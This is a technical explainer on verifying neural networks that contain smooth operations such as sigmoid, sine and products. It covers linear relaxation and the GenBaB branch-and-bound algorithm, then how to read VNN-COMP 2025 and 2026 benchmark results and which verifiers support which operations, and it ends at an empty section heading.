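# Verifying neural networks with smooth operations: the benchmarks and how branch-and-bound tools performed

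## Smooth networks and how branch-and-bound verifies them

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove that the trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. For an image classifier, a typical requirement is that changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 never alters the predicted class. Testing can find a violation but cannot rule one out, because the region contains too many images to try. A verifier is a program that attempts the proof. It may succeed, find an input that violates the requirement, or run out of time.

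Most verifiers were originally developed for networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A network of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise-linear, meaning its input space divides into finitely many regions and the network is a linear function plus a constant on each. Many networks instead contain smooth operations, which curve, such as the sigmoid, tanh, sine, GELU, softmax or the product of two variables. These operations affect both what a verifier can guarantee and how long it takes.

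Much of the evidence about smooth networks comes from one tool, α,β-CROWN (also written alpha-beta-CROWN). It won the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, the field's yearly competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It splits smooth operations with GenBaB, an algorithm that Shi, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*.

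### The verification problem

Let f be the network and C the region of inputs in question. A second function turns the output of f into a single number that is positive exactly when the output is acceptable. Together the two make a function h, and the task is to prove that

h(x) > 0 for every x in C.

For a classifier, h(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. C is usually a box around one image, containing every x whose coordinates each differ from that image's by at most epsilon.

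The same form covers much more than classifiers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to control systems, where a neural network steers a physical process. There h may be V(x) − V(g(x)), where g(x) is the state one time step after x and V is a Lyapunov function. This function is a kind of energy that has to fall at every step if the system is to settle. The controller, the equations of motion and V form one computation graph, a chain of elementary operations, and the verifier bounds its output.

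A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Both definitions assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but the network runs in floating point. Ladner and colleagues point out that whether an input extremely close to a property's boundary counts as a violation may therefore depend on numerical details of how the network runs.

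### Linear relaxation and bound propagation

Computing the exact minimum of h is NP-complete even for ReLU networks, so verifiers compute a lower bound instead. If the bound is positive, the property holds.

The verifier's basic tool is the linear relaxation, a pair of linear functions that bound a nonlinear operation from below and above. The bounds hold over the whole interval from l to u, where l and u are limits the verifier has computed for the operation's input z, called its pre-activation. For a ReLU with l < 0 < u, the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line is αz for any α between 0 and 1. For a sigmoid, the choice of lines depends on where the interval lies. To the right of 0, the sigmoid bends downwards, so the chord between the two ends of the interval lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. To the left of 0, the chord lies above the curve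 and any tangent lies below it. An interval that straddles 0 needs a line that touches the curve at one point and may also pass through one of the curve's endpoints on the interval.

Bound propagation strings these relaxations together, working backwards from the output:

1. Start with h itself, which is trivially a linear function of the last operation's output.
2. Replace that output by a linear function of the operation's inputs. Where its coefficient is positive, use the lower line, and where it is negative, the upper line. The result is still a valid lower bound on h.
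3. Repeat, operation by operation, until only the network's input x is left. Now h(x) ≥ A·x + c for a row of coefficients A and a constant c.
4. Take the minimum over the box. For a box of half-width epsilon around x₀ it equals A·x₀ + c minus epsilon times the sum of the absolute values in A.

Step 2 requires the interval [l, u] for each pre-activation. To find it, the verifier treats that neuron as the output and runs the same procedure on the part of the network before it. Loose intervals early in the network therefore produce loose lines, which produce even looser intervals in later layers. The extra computation is modest, and auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN is built on, derives all these bounds automatically from a PyTorch model.

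Each bounding line has an adjustable parameter, which is the slope α for a ReLU and the point of tangency for a smooth function. α,β-CROWN tunes these parameters by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. In the longer preprint of the GenBaB paper, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) extended this tuning to sine, GELU and products. Sine is the most complicated of these because one interval may contain several peaks and troughs, and a binary search has to find the range of tangent points whose lines stay on the correct side of the curve.

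### Splitting a ReLU and splitting a curve

A negative bound is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the lines may be too loose. Branch-and-bound deals with the second case by splitting the problem into smaller ones and bounding each. It discards those with a positive bound and splits the rest again, until none remain or time runs out. Counterexamples usually come from a separate search such as a PGD attack, which follows the network's gradient towards a violation.

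Branch-and-bound can split either the input region C or the interval of a single pre-activation inside the network. Splitting C shrinks every pre-activation interval and works well for a controller with a handful of state variables. Li and colleagues describe GPU runs that process tens of thousands of the resulting boxes at once. For images, input splitting produces too many boxes. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each one once would produce 2^3,072 boxes. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives this curse of dimensionality as its reason for splitting pre-activation intervals instead, which leaves C unchanged.

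For a ReLU, the obvious place for activation splitting to divide the input range is z = 0. The ReLU is the constant 0 when z ≤ 0 and equals z when z ≥ 0. Each piece is exactly linear, so splitting permanently removes the relaxation error at that neuron. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N combinations of pieces, and once a piece is chosen for every ReLU, the whole network is one linear map plus a constant, as *Learning to Split* (2025) sets out. The number of combinations is finite but usually far too large to enumerate.

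That argument holds only if the verifier includes the cut as a constraint when it computes the new bound. For example, if x and y each range over [−1, 1] and one ReLU receives x − y, then choosing its positive side means x ≥ y. Plain bound propagation cannot use that fact when it bounds another neuron that receives x + y. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) showed how to include such constraints with little extra computation, through multipliers that the verifier tunes along with the slopes. Without these constraints, or some computationally intensive extra check, the search can fail to detect that a combination of choices is impossible, so it is no longer complete even for ReLU networks.

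A sigmoid stays curved on every piece of its input interval, no matter where or how many times the interval is split. More splits bring the linear bounds closer to the function but never make them exact.

### Two sigmoids, worked through

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to see the consequence. Write sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and let

h(x) = sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(−x).

The two terms always add up to 1. The property to prove is h(x) > 0.9 for all x in [−4, 4], which holds comfortably. But a verifier that relaxes each sigmoid separately cannot use this identity, so it has to prove the property by computing bounds.

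On the full interval, both pre-activations range over [−4, 4]. The line that stays below the sigmoid on this range and is highest at z = 0 touches the curve near z = −1.54 and meets it again at z = 4. It has slope 0.145 and height 0.400 at zero. Using it for both neurons gives 0.400 + 0.145x for the first and 0.400 − 0.145x for the second. The slopes cancel, so the lower bound on h is about 0.80. No other pair of lines gives a higher bound, because neither line can be higher than 0.400 at x = 0. Since 0.80 is below 0.9, the verifier has to split.

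Branch-and-bound first splits the input range at 0. On the right half, [0, 4], the first sigmoid curves downwards throughout, so its best lower line is the chord from (0, 0.5) to (4, 0.982). The second sigmoid receives inputs between −4 and 0, where it curves upwards, so any tangent is a valid lower line. The best tangent is the one with the same slope as the chord, at z ≈ −1.81. The bound rises to 0.86, which is still too low to prove the property. Splitting again at 2 completes the proof.

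| Part of the input | Line under the first sigmoid | Line under the second | Bound on h |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−4, 4] | 0.400 + 0.145x | 0.400 − 0.145x | 0.80 |
| [0, 4] | 0.500 + 0.121x | 0.359 − 0.121x | 0.86 |
| [0, 2] | 0.500 + 0.190x | 0.459 − 0.190x | 0.96 |
| [2, 4] | 0.780 + 0.051x | 0.199 − 0.051x | 0.98 |

The left half is the mirror image, with a cut at −2 and the roles of the two sigmoids swapped. All four final pieces have bounds above 0.9, so the property holds on the whole interval. The proof took seven bound computations: one for the full interval, two for the halves and four for the quarters.

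The property h(x) ≥ 1 is also true, but no finite number of pieces can prove it. On any interval of positive width, a straight line under a sigmoid must run strictly below it somewhere between the ends, so the sum of the two lines falls below 1. Halving the width cuts the shortfall to roughly a quarter. Pieces one unit wide bring the worst bound to 0.988, and 32 pieces of width 0.25 would be enough to prove h(x) > 0.999. For h(x) ≥ 1, the verifier would keep splitting until its time limit and report no answer.

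The ReLU network 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x also equals 1 everywhere, but it behaves differently. Its first lower bound on [−4, 4] is a loose −1. After a single split at 0, however, both ReLUs are linear on each half, so the lower bound becomes exactly 1, which proves that the output is at least 1.

### What is left of completeness

Branch-and-bound with linear relaxations is complete for piecewise-linear networks but not for smooth ones. Nobody knows whether any method is complete for smooth networks. Isac, Zohar and colleagues proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) that deciding properties of networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU is equivalent to a problem Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s, which is to find an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order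 and the exponential function. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still gives the status of the problem as unknown.

There are two partial answers, but neither provides a practical tool. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) proves the same result by a different method. For sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, *Verisig* (2018) proves decidability without relying on the conjecture, under mild assumptions on the weights.

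The difficulty comes only from properties that hold or fail by no margin, so allowing a small tolerance removes it. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) makes its verification algorithm stop as soon as it finds a point where the margin is at most some small δ, rather than requiring a margin of 0 or less. Under mild assumptions, the algorithm then always terminates with either a proof or a point that violates the property or comes within δ of doing so. If a property is true but its margin is under δ, the algorithm may return such a near-counterexample instead of a proof. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) takes a related approach that works for any activation function whose slope stays bounded on bounded intervals. It encloses each activation between step functions, which gives lower and upper bounds on the exact minimum margin.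 The gap between these bounds narrows in proportion to the width of the steps, and the method gives no verdict only when 0 falls between them. Isac and colleagues note that computing a network's output range up to a fixed tolerance is NP-complete for both smooth activations and ReLU, which puts the approximate smooth problem in the same complexity class as the exact ReLU problem.

In practice, the main concern is therefore the margin. Few real properties sit exactly on the boundary, as h(x) ≥ 1 does, but many sit close to it, and the number of pieces needed grows as the margin shrinks. In the example, which has one input and two neurons, the number rose from 4 for a margin of 0.1 to about 32 for a margin of 0.001. In a network with hundreds of neurons, such counts multiply together, and a time limit of a few minutes can expire long before the bounds become positive.

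### The GenBaB algorithm

GenBaB extends activation splitting to arbitrary nonlinear operations. It computes bounds with existing bound propagation methods and adds a way to choose where to split, a choice that ReLU doesn't require because it is split at zero. On one small network with sine activations, it raised the number of properties proved from 4 to 60 out of 100.

1. Run ordinary bound propagation once. If the bound on h is positive, stop: the property holds. Otherwise keep the pre-activation intervals, together with the linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the input x.
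2. Open a pool of subproblems. Each one is a complete list of pre-activation intervals, and the pool starts with the single list from step 1.
3. Take a subproblem from the pool, choose a neuron in it and a split point p, and replace that neuron's interval [l, u] by [l, p] in one copy and [p, u] in another.
4. Compute a new bound on h for each copy, with the cut included as a constraint in the manner of *Beta-CROWN*. Discard a copy whose bound is positive and return the other kind to the pool.
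5. Repeat until the pool is empty, which proves the property, or until the time limit.

In practice, a GPU handles many subproblems at a time. To save work, step 4 leaves the intervals of all the other neurons unchanged, which can weaken the bound. In the two-sigmoid example, if we had cut only the first neuron's interval, to [0, 2], and kept [−4, 4] for the second, the bound would have reached 0.90 instead of 0.96, even with the best possible multipliers, and the second sigmoid would need its own cut.

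GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how good the bounds would be after each possible split, because computing them all would be far too slow with hundreds of neurons. It makes the estimate with a score that Shi and colleagues call Bound Propagation with Shortcuts. Since the other intervals stay fixed, splitting a neuron changes only the relaxations of the operations that it feeds directly. The verifier recomputes those, which yields a bound on h of the form A·v + c, where v is the neuron's value. It then skips the layers between the neuron and the input by replacing v with the linear bound in terms of x that it saved in step 1, and takes the minimum over the region. An older score for ReLU networks, BaBSR, stops one node before the neuron and discards the linear term that remains. This takes less computation, but Shi and colleagues found it often too imprecise for curved functions.

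Splitting an interval at its middle is the natural default, but often a poor choice. Shi and colleagues score a split point by the total area between the upper and lower lines on both sides of it, where a smaller area means a tighter relaxation. For a sine on [−2, 3], the middle is 0.5, but the area is smallest with a split at about 1.52, close to the peak. Finding the best point for every split during the run would take too long, so GenBaB computes these points beforehand for a grid of possible intervals, stores them in a table, and looks up the entry nearest to the current interval. If the table has no valid point, GenBaB splits at the middle.

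The grid covers bounds between −5 and 5. For functions of one variable, Shi and colleagues used steps of 0.01, which gives about a million pairs of bounds and a 4 MB table. A product has two inputs, so four bounds, and they coarsened the step to 0.1 but still needed 800 MB. Filling the table took 49 to 112 seconds for networks with a single type of activation and about twelve and a half minutes for networks with products. Each network needs this only once, because the same table can be used to verify any number of properties.

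**Products.** The relaxation of xy on a box consists of planes instead of lines. Suppose x is at least a and y is at least b. Then (x − a)(y − b) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ bx + ay − ab.

The upper ends of the two intervals give a second lower plane in the same way, and pairing the lower end of one interval with the upper end of the other gives two upper planes. Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a valid lower bound, so the weight becomes another parameter to tune. The gap between xy and the first lower plane is (x − a)(y − b), which is at most the product of the two interval widths. Halving either interval halves this maximum gap, but the surface stays curved no matter how many times the intervals are halved.

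With products, a neuron also may not correspond to a single nonlinearity. In an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next, the memory value enters both a multiplication and a tanh, so splitting its interval once tightens both relaxations. GenBaB therefore splits the value itself, whatever operations it feeds, and picks the split point that minimises the sum of the areas (volumes for a product) over all of them.

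### Networks with smooth operations

A smooth operation can come from the activation function, the architecture, or the property being verified. For example, verifying a plain ReLU network involves a smooth operation if the property multiplies two of the network's outputs or takes the sine of one. The first four rows of the table follow the networks that Shi and colleagues tested, and the last row follows Li and colleagues.

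| Kind of network | Smooth operations in the verification problem |
|---|---|
| Feedforward and convolutional classifiers | sigmoid, tanh, sine or GELU as the activation |
| LSTMs | sigmoid, tanh and products of two variables |
| Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches | products, division, squares, square roots and exponentials, alongside ReLU |
| Networks that predict the operating plan of an electric grid (AC optimal power flow) | sigmoid, sine, products and squares, alongside ReLU; many come from the physical constraints in the property |
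| Neural controllers with a Lyapunov function | any smooth activation in the controller or the Lyapunov function, and any curved term in the equations of motion |

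## How to read a benchmark result

In VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, research groups and companies propose benchmarks, teams submit verifiers, and the organisers run the tools and publish the result counts. The score at the top of each table is relative to the best tool, so a verifier can score 100 on a benchmark and still leave a third of its instances unsolved.

### Time limits, machines and tracks

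The proposer of a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance, and the limits together may not exceed six hours, so a benchmark with 100 instances can allow an average of 3.6 minutes each. Some benchmarks exceed the cap. Ladner and colleagues list 15 hours for one 2026 benchmark and 11.5 hours for the 69 power-grid instances, or ten minutes each. On the vision transformers, a tool has 100 seconds per instance. "Unsolved" in these tables therefore means unsolved within a few minutes, and a user who can leave a verifier running overnight may do better.

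Each team picks one of three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two have fewer processors and a GPU with 16 or 24 GB of memory. The organisers measure how long each tool takes to start on a trivial network and adjust its limits accordingly. Teams supply their own settings, and many tune them for each benchmark, so the results reflect how a verifier performs when its developers configure it.

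Participants vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking. A benchmark with votes from at least half of the participants enters the regular track, and one with fewer votes enters the extended track, which is ranked separately. In 2025 the vision transformers, the power-grid networks and an object detector with sigmoids were all in the extended track, so the main ranking that year was based mostly on ReLU networks. All three moved to the regular track in 2026.

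### From a score to the unsolved share

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong one. It gets 0 for a timeout, a crash or an answer of "unknown". For each benchmark, the organisers then divide each tool's points by the highest total any tool reached and multiply by 100.

The vision transformer benchmark of 2025 has 200 instances. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures below, except for the last column, which is calculated from the others. PyRAT and NeuralSAT are two verifiers in the competition.

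| Tool | Proved | Falsified | Points | Score | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 125 | 0 | 1,250 | 100.0 | 62.5% | 75 (37.5%) |
| PyRAT | 83 | 0 | 830 | 66.4 | 41.5% | 117 (58.5%) |
| NeuralSAT | 67 | 0 | 670 | 53.6 | 33.5% | 133 (66.5%) |

The score of 100 means only that no other tool did better. A year later, α,β-CROWN proved 123 instances, two fewer than before, and its score dropped to 61.5 because another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200.

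The number of unsolved instances in any of these tables is the total minus the proved instances, the falsified instances and any penalties. Dividing that number by the total gives the unsolved share. If a table omits the total, dividing a tool's solved count by its solved percentage gives it (here 125 / 0.625 = 200). Subtracting the "Solved" percentage from 100% would count wrong answers as unsolved, because that column leaves them out.

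α,β-CROWN left 75 instances open, but PyRAT or NeuralSAT may have proved some of them, so all the tools together left at most 75 open. Finding the exact number requires the results for each instance.

Proofs and counterexamples also need separate counts. On a 2026 benchmark of ReLU image classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 152 of 180 instances, but 127 of the answers were counterexamples. It proved 25 of the 53 instances without a counterexample, and this second ratio is the relevant one for someone who expects their property to hold. The summary tables count both kinds of answer as "instances verified", so α,β-CROWN's 3,164 for 2026 include 1,182 counterexamples.

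### What a dash can mean

Both competition reports end with a table with a row for each instance and a column for each tool. Each cell contains a running time, a red cross for a penalty, or a dash. A dash marks any result that earned 0 points, so the table alone doesn't show whether the tool timed out, crashed, or does not support the network. The neighbouring cells and the developers' description of the tool often rule out some of these causes.

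ACAS Xu, a set of small ReLU networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, has a time limit of 116 seconds per instance. In 2026 a new tool, Agate, had dashes on the first six instances and then times of 97, 51 and 38 seconds on the next three. Agate can evidently load these networks, and it needs much of the limit even when it succeeds, so the six dashes are probably timeouts. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier, had dashes on all nine. It computes bounds but never branches, and it returns "unknown" if the bounds are not tight enough, so more time would not help.

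If a tool solves some instances of a network, it supports that network, so its dashes there stand for timeouts, memory failures or answers of "unknown". If it solves none, the dashes could also mean that it doesn't support the network.

A tool can be missing from a benchmark's table because its team didn't enter that benchmark or because it timed out on every instance, in which case Ladner and colleagues omit it. The reader therefore has to check which benchmarks each team entered. For example, Bright and NNV are both missing from the 2026 table for the vision transformer benchmark. Bright supports only ReLU networks, and its developers didn't enter it in this benchmark. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, entered the whole regular track, including this benchmark, so its absence means that it solved none of the 200 instances. The reader can't tell from the printed results whether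 NNV ran out of time or failed on an operation such as softmax. The organisers publish every tool's raw result file, and if the cause isn't clear from that, the only other way to find it is to run the tool on one instance and read its log.

### Properties the file format cannot express

A tool can also fail on the property. Each network comes as an ONNX file, a common exchange format for trained models, and each property as a file in the VNN-LIB language. The VNN-LIB file lists the conditions on inputs and outputs that a counterexample, an input that violates the property, would meet. The result tables therefore use "unsat" for a proved property (no counterexample exists) and "sat" for a falsified one.

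*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with VNN-LIB 1.0. That version had no precise grammar, and tools came to accept incompatible variants. It assumed one network with one input and one output. It could not specify whether numbers were 32-bit floats, 64-bit floats or exact reals, and it had no formal definition of what a file meant.

Proposers worked around these limits by building parts of the property into the network. The power-grid benchmark checks physical constraints that involve sines and cosines. VNN-LIB could not express these functions, so the constraints were appended to a plain ReLU network as extra layers. Another benchmark compares a controller's output with a linear function of its input, so its network has an added connection that copies the input to the output. Such a benchmark can be much harder to verify than the trained network inside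 it, and the verifier checks a different file from the one someone would deploy.

Version 2.0 allows several networks in one property, several inputs and outputs, conditions on hidden layers, and declared number types. It also has a formal grammar and semantics, which Roy and colleagues checked in the proof assistant Agda. Like version 1.0, it limits arithmetic to addition, subtraction and multiplication. A property can therefore multiply two outputs, but a sine must still be computed within the network.

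Every regular benchmark in 2026 came in both versions. Four benchmarks in the extended track came only in the new version, so a tool missing from their results may have lacked a parser for it.

### How proposers choose instances

Almost no benchmark is a random sample of the properties a user might want to prove. For the vision transformers, the proposers started from the CIFAR-10 test images and removed both images for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample and images that basic bound propagation could easily verify. They drew 100 of the remaining images for each of two networks. The removed images would have counted as solved, so 62.5% understates how often α,β-CROWN would reach an answer on ordinary test images.

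A 2026 benchmark of robustly trained image classifiers shows how large this effect can be. Its proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and 5% timed out. He then picked ten properties per network by running time: two that took under 10 seconds, two between 10 and 100, three between 100 and 1,000, and three that had timed out. In the competition, the same tool failed to solve 37% of these 60 instances on the same networks. The selection accounts for most of the difference, and the shorter time limit, about six minutes on average, explains some of the rest.

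Many benchmark proposers also build verifiers. The α,β-CROWN team proposed, alone or with others, 7 of the 23 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, including the vision transformers, the object detector and a set of networks for database and video-streaming systems. Until a benchmark appears, only its proposers can make sure that their tool loads the network. On a benchmark of Lyapunov functions from the same team, α,β-CROWN was the only tool listed in the 2025 results and solved all 80 instances. In 2026 Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers wrote largely with an AI coding assistant, also solved all 80, so the lack of other tools in 2025 was poor evidence that the problems were hard. On the other hand, the filter on the vision transformers removed exactly the instances that the simplest form of the team's own method could prove, which is unlikely to have made α,β-CROWN look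 better.

### Answers that are not proofs

The organisers usually do not know in advance whether a property holds. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the other tool loses 150 points. A tool that wrongly reports a proof is not penalised if no tool finds a counterexample.

This lets tools without sound methods score points. SobolBox treats the network as a black box. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising samples, and reports a property as proved if the extremes it found stay within bounds. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition tables list them as verified. On the power-grid benchmark in 2025, SobolBox took second place with 54 of 69 instances "verified", ahead of PyRAT with 36, and incurred no penalty. In 2026 it had no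 verified instances on that benchmark.

NNV mostly computes sound enclosures of a network's outputs. For networks too large for the sound methods, it also has a mode based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that guarantees the result only with some probability. The competition reports do not list the benchmarks on which NNV used this mode. In 2025 NNV came first on the object detector with 71 of 72 instances verified, ten more than α,β-CROWN, but a reader cannot tell from the table whether all 71 results are proofs.

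Bugs are harder to spot than declared limitations. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the verifier Marabou reported in 2023 that it had proved every instance of the vision transformer benchmark. The result was later found to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. No competitor had a counterexample to contradict it, since the benchmark's proposers had filtered out instances with known counterexamples.

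ACT's 200 out of 200 in 2026 deserves suspicion for the same reason. The benchmark has almost no false properties that could expose an error, and the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved only 123 instances. Elsewhere in the same competition, ACT incurred ten penalties, and on a benchmark of ReLU classifiers for CIFAR-100 images it proved 35 instances while α,β-CROWN proved 127. This doesn't refute ACT's claim, but until someone checks it independently, 123 is the safer figure for what verifiers can prove on this benchmark. The claim also affected scores in the main ranking, where α,β-CROWN finished 56 points below the maximum of 2,400. Its gap to ACT on this benchmark accounted for 38.5 of those points.

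Tools receive penalties for reporting a violation without a valid counterexample, as well as for false proofs. Agate received 955 penalties in 2026, and its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out.

### Counterexamples close to the boundary

In 2025 the organisers noticed that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because the two round differently. So they scored the whole competition twice. In the first scoring, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when they replayed it. In the second, they allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

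Some results differed sharply between the two scorings, even though the tools' answers were identical. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, NNV reported 190 of 200 instances as proved, and with no tolerance it scored 100 while α,β-CROWN scored 67.9. With the tolerance, other tools' counterexamples overturned 19 of NNV's proofs, so its score fell to 0 and α,β-CROWN's rose to 100. Across the regular track, the number of SobolBox answers counted as wrong rose from 55 to 437. Anyone who quotes a 2025 result should therefore say which scoring it comes from, although the vision transformer figures are the same in both.

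Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the permitted region, but its output has a small tolerance. The organisers run the network on the input in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the tool that found the counterexample gets 10 points and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets 10 points, but no other tool loses points.

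Two contradictory answers to the same instance can both earn points, as happened on a new cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, which accounts for all 50, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each received credit for 17 counterexamples. The organisers therefore accepted both a proof and a counterexample on at least one instance. Such a property is best treated as having no margin, whatever a verifier reports.

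### A benchmark with hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark to detect false proofs that ordinary competitions miss. They train networks to have counterexamples that they know about but attacks cannot find. A verifier that claims to have proved a property with a known counterexample must have a bug.

They construct it in four steps:

1. Take a set of synthetic inputs with labels. For half of them, choose a random point within epsilon of the input, far enough away that a network can give it a different label, and assign it a random wrong class.
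2. Train the network to misclassify these planted points, but only narrowly. The training stops pushing once the wrong class leads by a small margin, because a larger lead makes the point easier for an attack to find.
3. At the same time, train the network to classify everything else near the inputs correctly, using the perturbations that an attack finds. The two aims conflict, and training on only the newest perturbations kept undoing earlier progress, so Zhou and colleagues keep those from several recent rounds.
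4. Discard every planted point that did not become a counterexample, and every instance on which a stronger attack succeeds.

The other half of the inputs have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume every property is false. The benchmark contains 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. All three use methods that are sound in theory, so the errors were in the implementations.

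The collection includes vision transformers and networks with sigmoid and tanh activations as well as ReLU networks, so it is one of the few direct checks on how a verifier handles smooth operations. A false claim proves that the tool has a bug, but a tool whose bounds are too loose to prove anything will still pass.

Since 2025, VNN-COMP has used a smaller version of the benchmark, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. All 50 properties that year were false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to each. NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, reported 18. In the scoring without tolerance, both tools earned points for these false proofs, which accounted for CORA's entire score of 36. The counterexamples evidently violated the properties by so little that an exact replay did not confirm them. With a tolerance of one millionth,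 all 30 answers were penalized. The 2026 edition had 60 instances. Five tools, including CORA, each proved 14 of them, while NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN one.

The competition's version of Zhou and colleagues' collection contains only ReLU networks, as does the competition's other test of verifiers, which encodes logic puzzles with known answers. Neither tests a tool's code for sigmoids, products or softmax, so a tool that makes no errors on both could still have bugs in that code. Before relying on a proof about a smooth network, a user can run the same version of the tool on the sigmoid, tanh and transformer models in the full collection.

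## Which verifiers accept smooth operations

Eleven of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 can load a network that contains a sigmoid. Fewer can bound a sine or a softmax, and α,β-CROWN is the only one whose developers say it branches on smooth operations. Lists of supported operations rarely show whether a tool can load, bound or branch on each one, so a tool may load a network with a listed operation and still have little chance of finding a proof.

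### Reading, bounding and branching

A tool reads a network if it can convert the ONNX file into its own format and run it. That is enough to find counterexamples but not to prove a property. One aerospace network in the 2026 competition contains a squaring operation, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and n2v each found counterexamples for all six of its properties. Because all six properties are false, these results don't show whether any of the four tools can bound the squaring operation.

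Verifiers can also fail to read operations that involve no curves. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which concerns networks that encode data for noisy channels, reports that the CROWN family of tools has no native support for PReLU or transposed convolution. PReLU is a ReLU with a trained slope for negative inputs, and a transposed convolution is a linear layer. Agate could not handle operations whose output shape depends on the input, such as dynamic slicing.

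To bound a network's output, the tool also needs a sound enclosure for every operation. A single bounding pass is sometimes enough to prove an instance. On the power-grid benchmark, SuperSimple, which computes bounds but never branches, proved 17 of 69 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 62.

If its first bounds don't prove the property, a tool that cannot branch on smooth operations can instead split the input region or split ReLUs elsewhere in the network. Neither option helps much with an image classifier built only from sigmoids, which has thousands of inputs and no ReLUs, so the tool can barely improve on its first bounds.

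### Support by operation

The table combines the developers' descriptions with the competition results. "Yes" means the developers name the operation, or the tool proved properties of networks that cannot be bounded without handling it. "Likely" and "unclear" mark weaker evidence, explained below the table, and a dash means there is no good evidence either way.

| Tool | Sigmoid or tanh | GELU | Sine and cosine | Products and squares | Softmax | What it splits |
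|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | both | yes | yes | yes | yes | inputs, ReLUs or smooth operations |
| Vibecheck | sigmoid | – | yes | yes | yes | not specified |
| PyRAT | sigmoid | – | likely | yes | yes | inputs or ReLUs |
| NeuralSAT | both | – | likely | yes | yes | inputs or ReLUs |
| CORA | sigmoid | – | – | – | – | inputs and neurons together |
| n2v | sigmoid, likely | – | unclear | unclear | unclear | ReLUs, in exact mode |
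| NNV | sigmoid, likely | – | unclear | unclear | – | ReLUs, in exact mode |
| Marabou | sigmoid | – | – | – | unclear | ReLUs, and sigmoids where needed |
| VeriNet | both | – | – | – | – | neurons |
| nnenum | no | no | no | no | no | ReLUs |
| Bright | no | no | no | no | no | ReLUs |

The GELU column is nearly empty because GELU doesn't appear in any of the benchmark descriptions in Ladner and colleagues. Tanh doesn't appear in them either. A tool with "sigmoid" in the table may well accept tanh too, but the competition doesn't test it.

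The sine column is based on the power-grid benchmark, which has 69 instances across nine networks. α,β-CROWN solved 68 instances and Vibecheck 66, so both must handle nearly everything in the benchmark. PyRAT proved 34 and NeuralSAT 45, but these totals don't show which networks the instances came from, so they are weaker evidence that either tool supports any single operation.

NNV and n2v raise a further doubt because both have a statistical mode whose answers are not proofs. n2v is credited with 20 proofs on the vision transformers. Actual proofs would require bounds on products and softmax, but the results do not show which mode n2v used.

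### Linear bounds with activation splitting

α,β-CROWN combines tuned linear relaxations with GenBaB, which splits smooth operations as well as ReLUs. A softmax needs no special treatment. The tool breaks it down into exponentials, a sum and a division, and can cut the intervals of the curved parts.

The developers have added techniques that discard parts of the search early. If a linear bound on the output is positive on part of the input region, the property holds there and only the rest still needs checking. Kaulen and colleagues include the team's description of one such technique, Clip-and-Verify, which removes the verified part and uses the smaller region to tighten the intervals inside the network. It works with both input splitting and activation splitting. The team says it can reduce the problem size and running time by more than half on Lyapunov functions.

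### Zonotopes with input splitting

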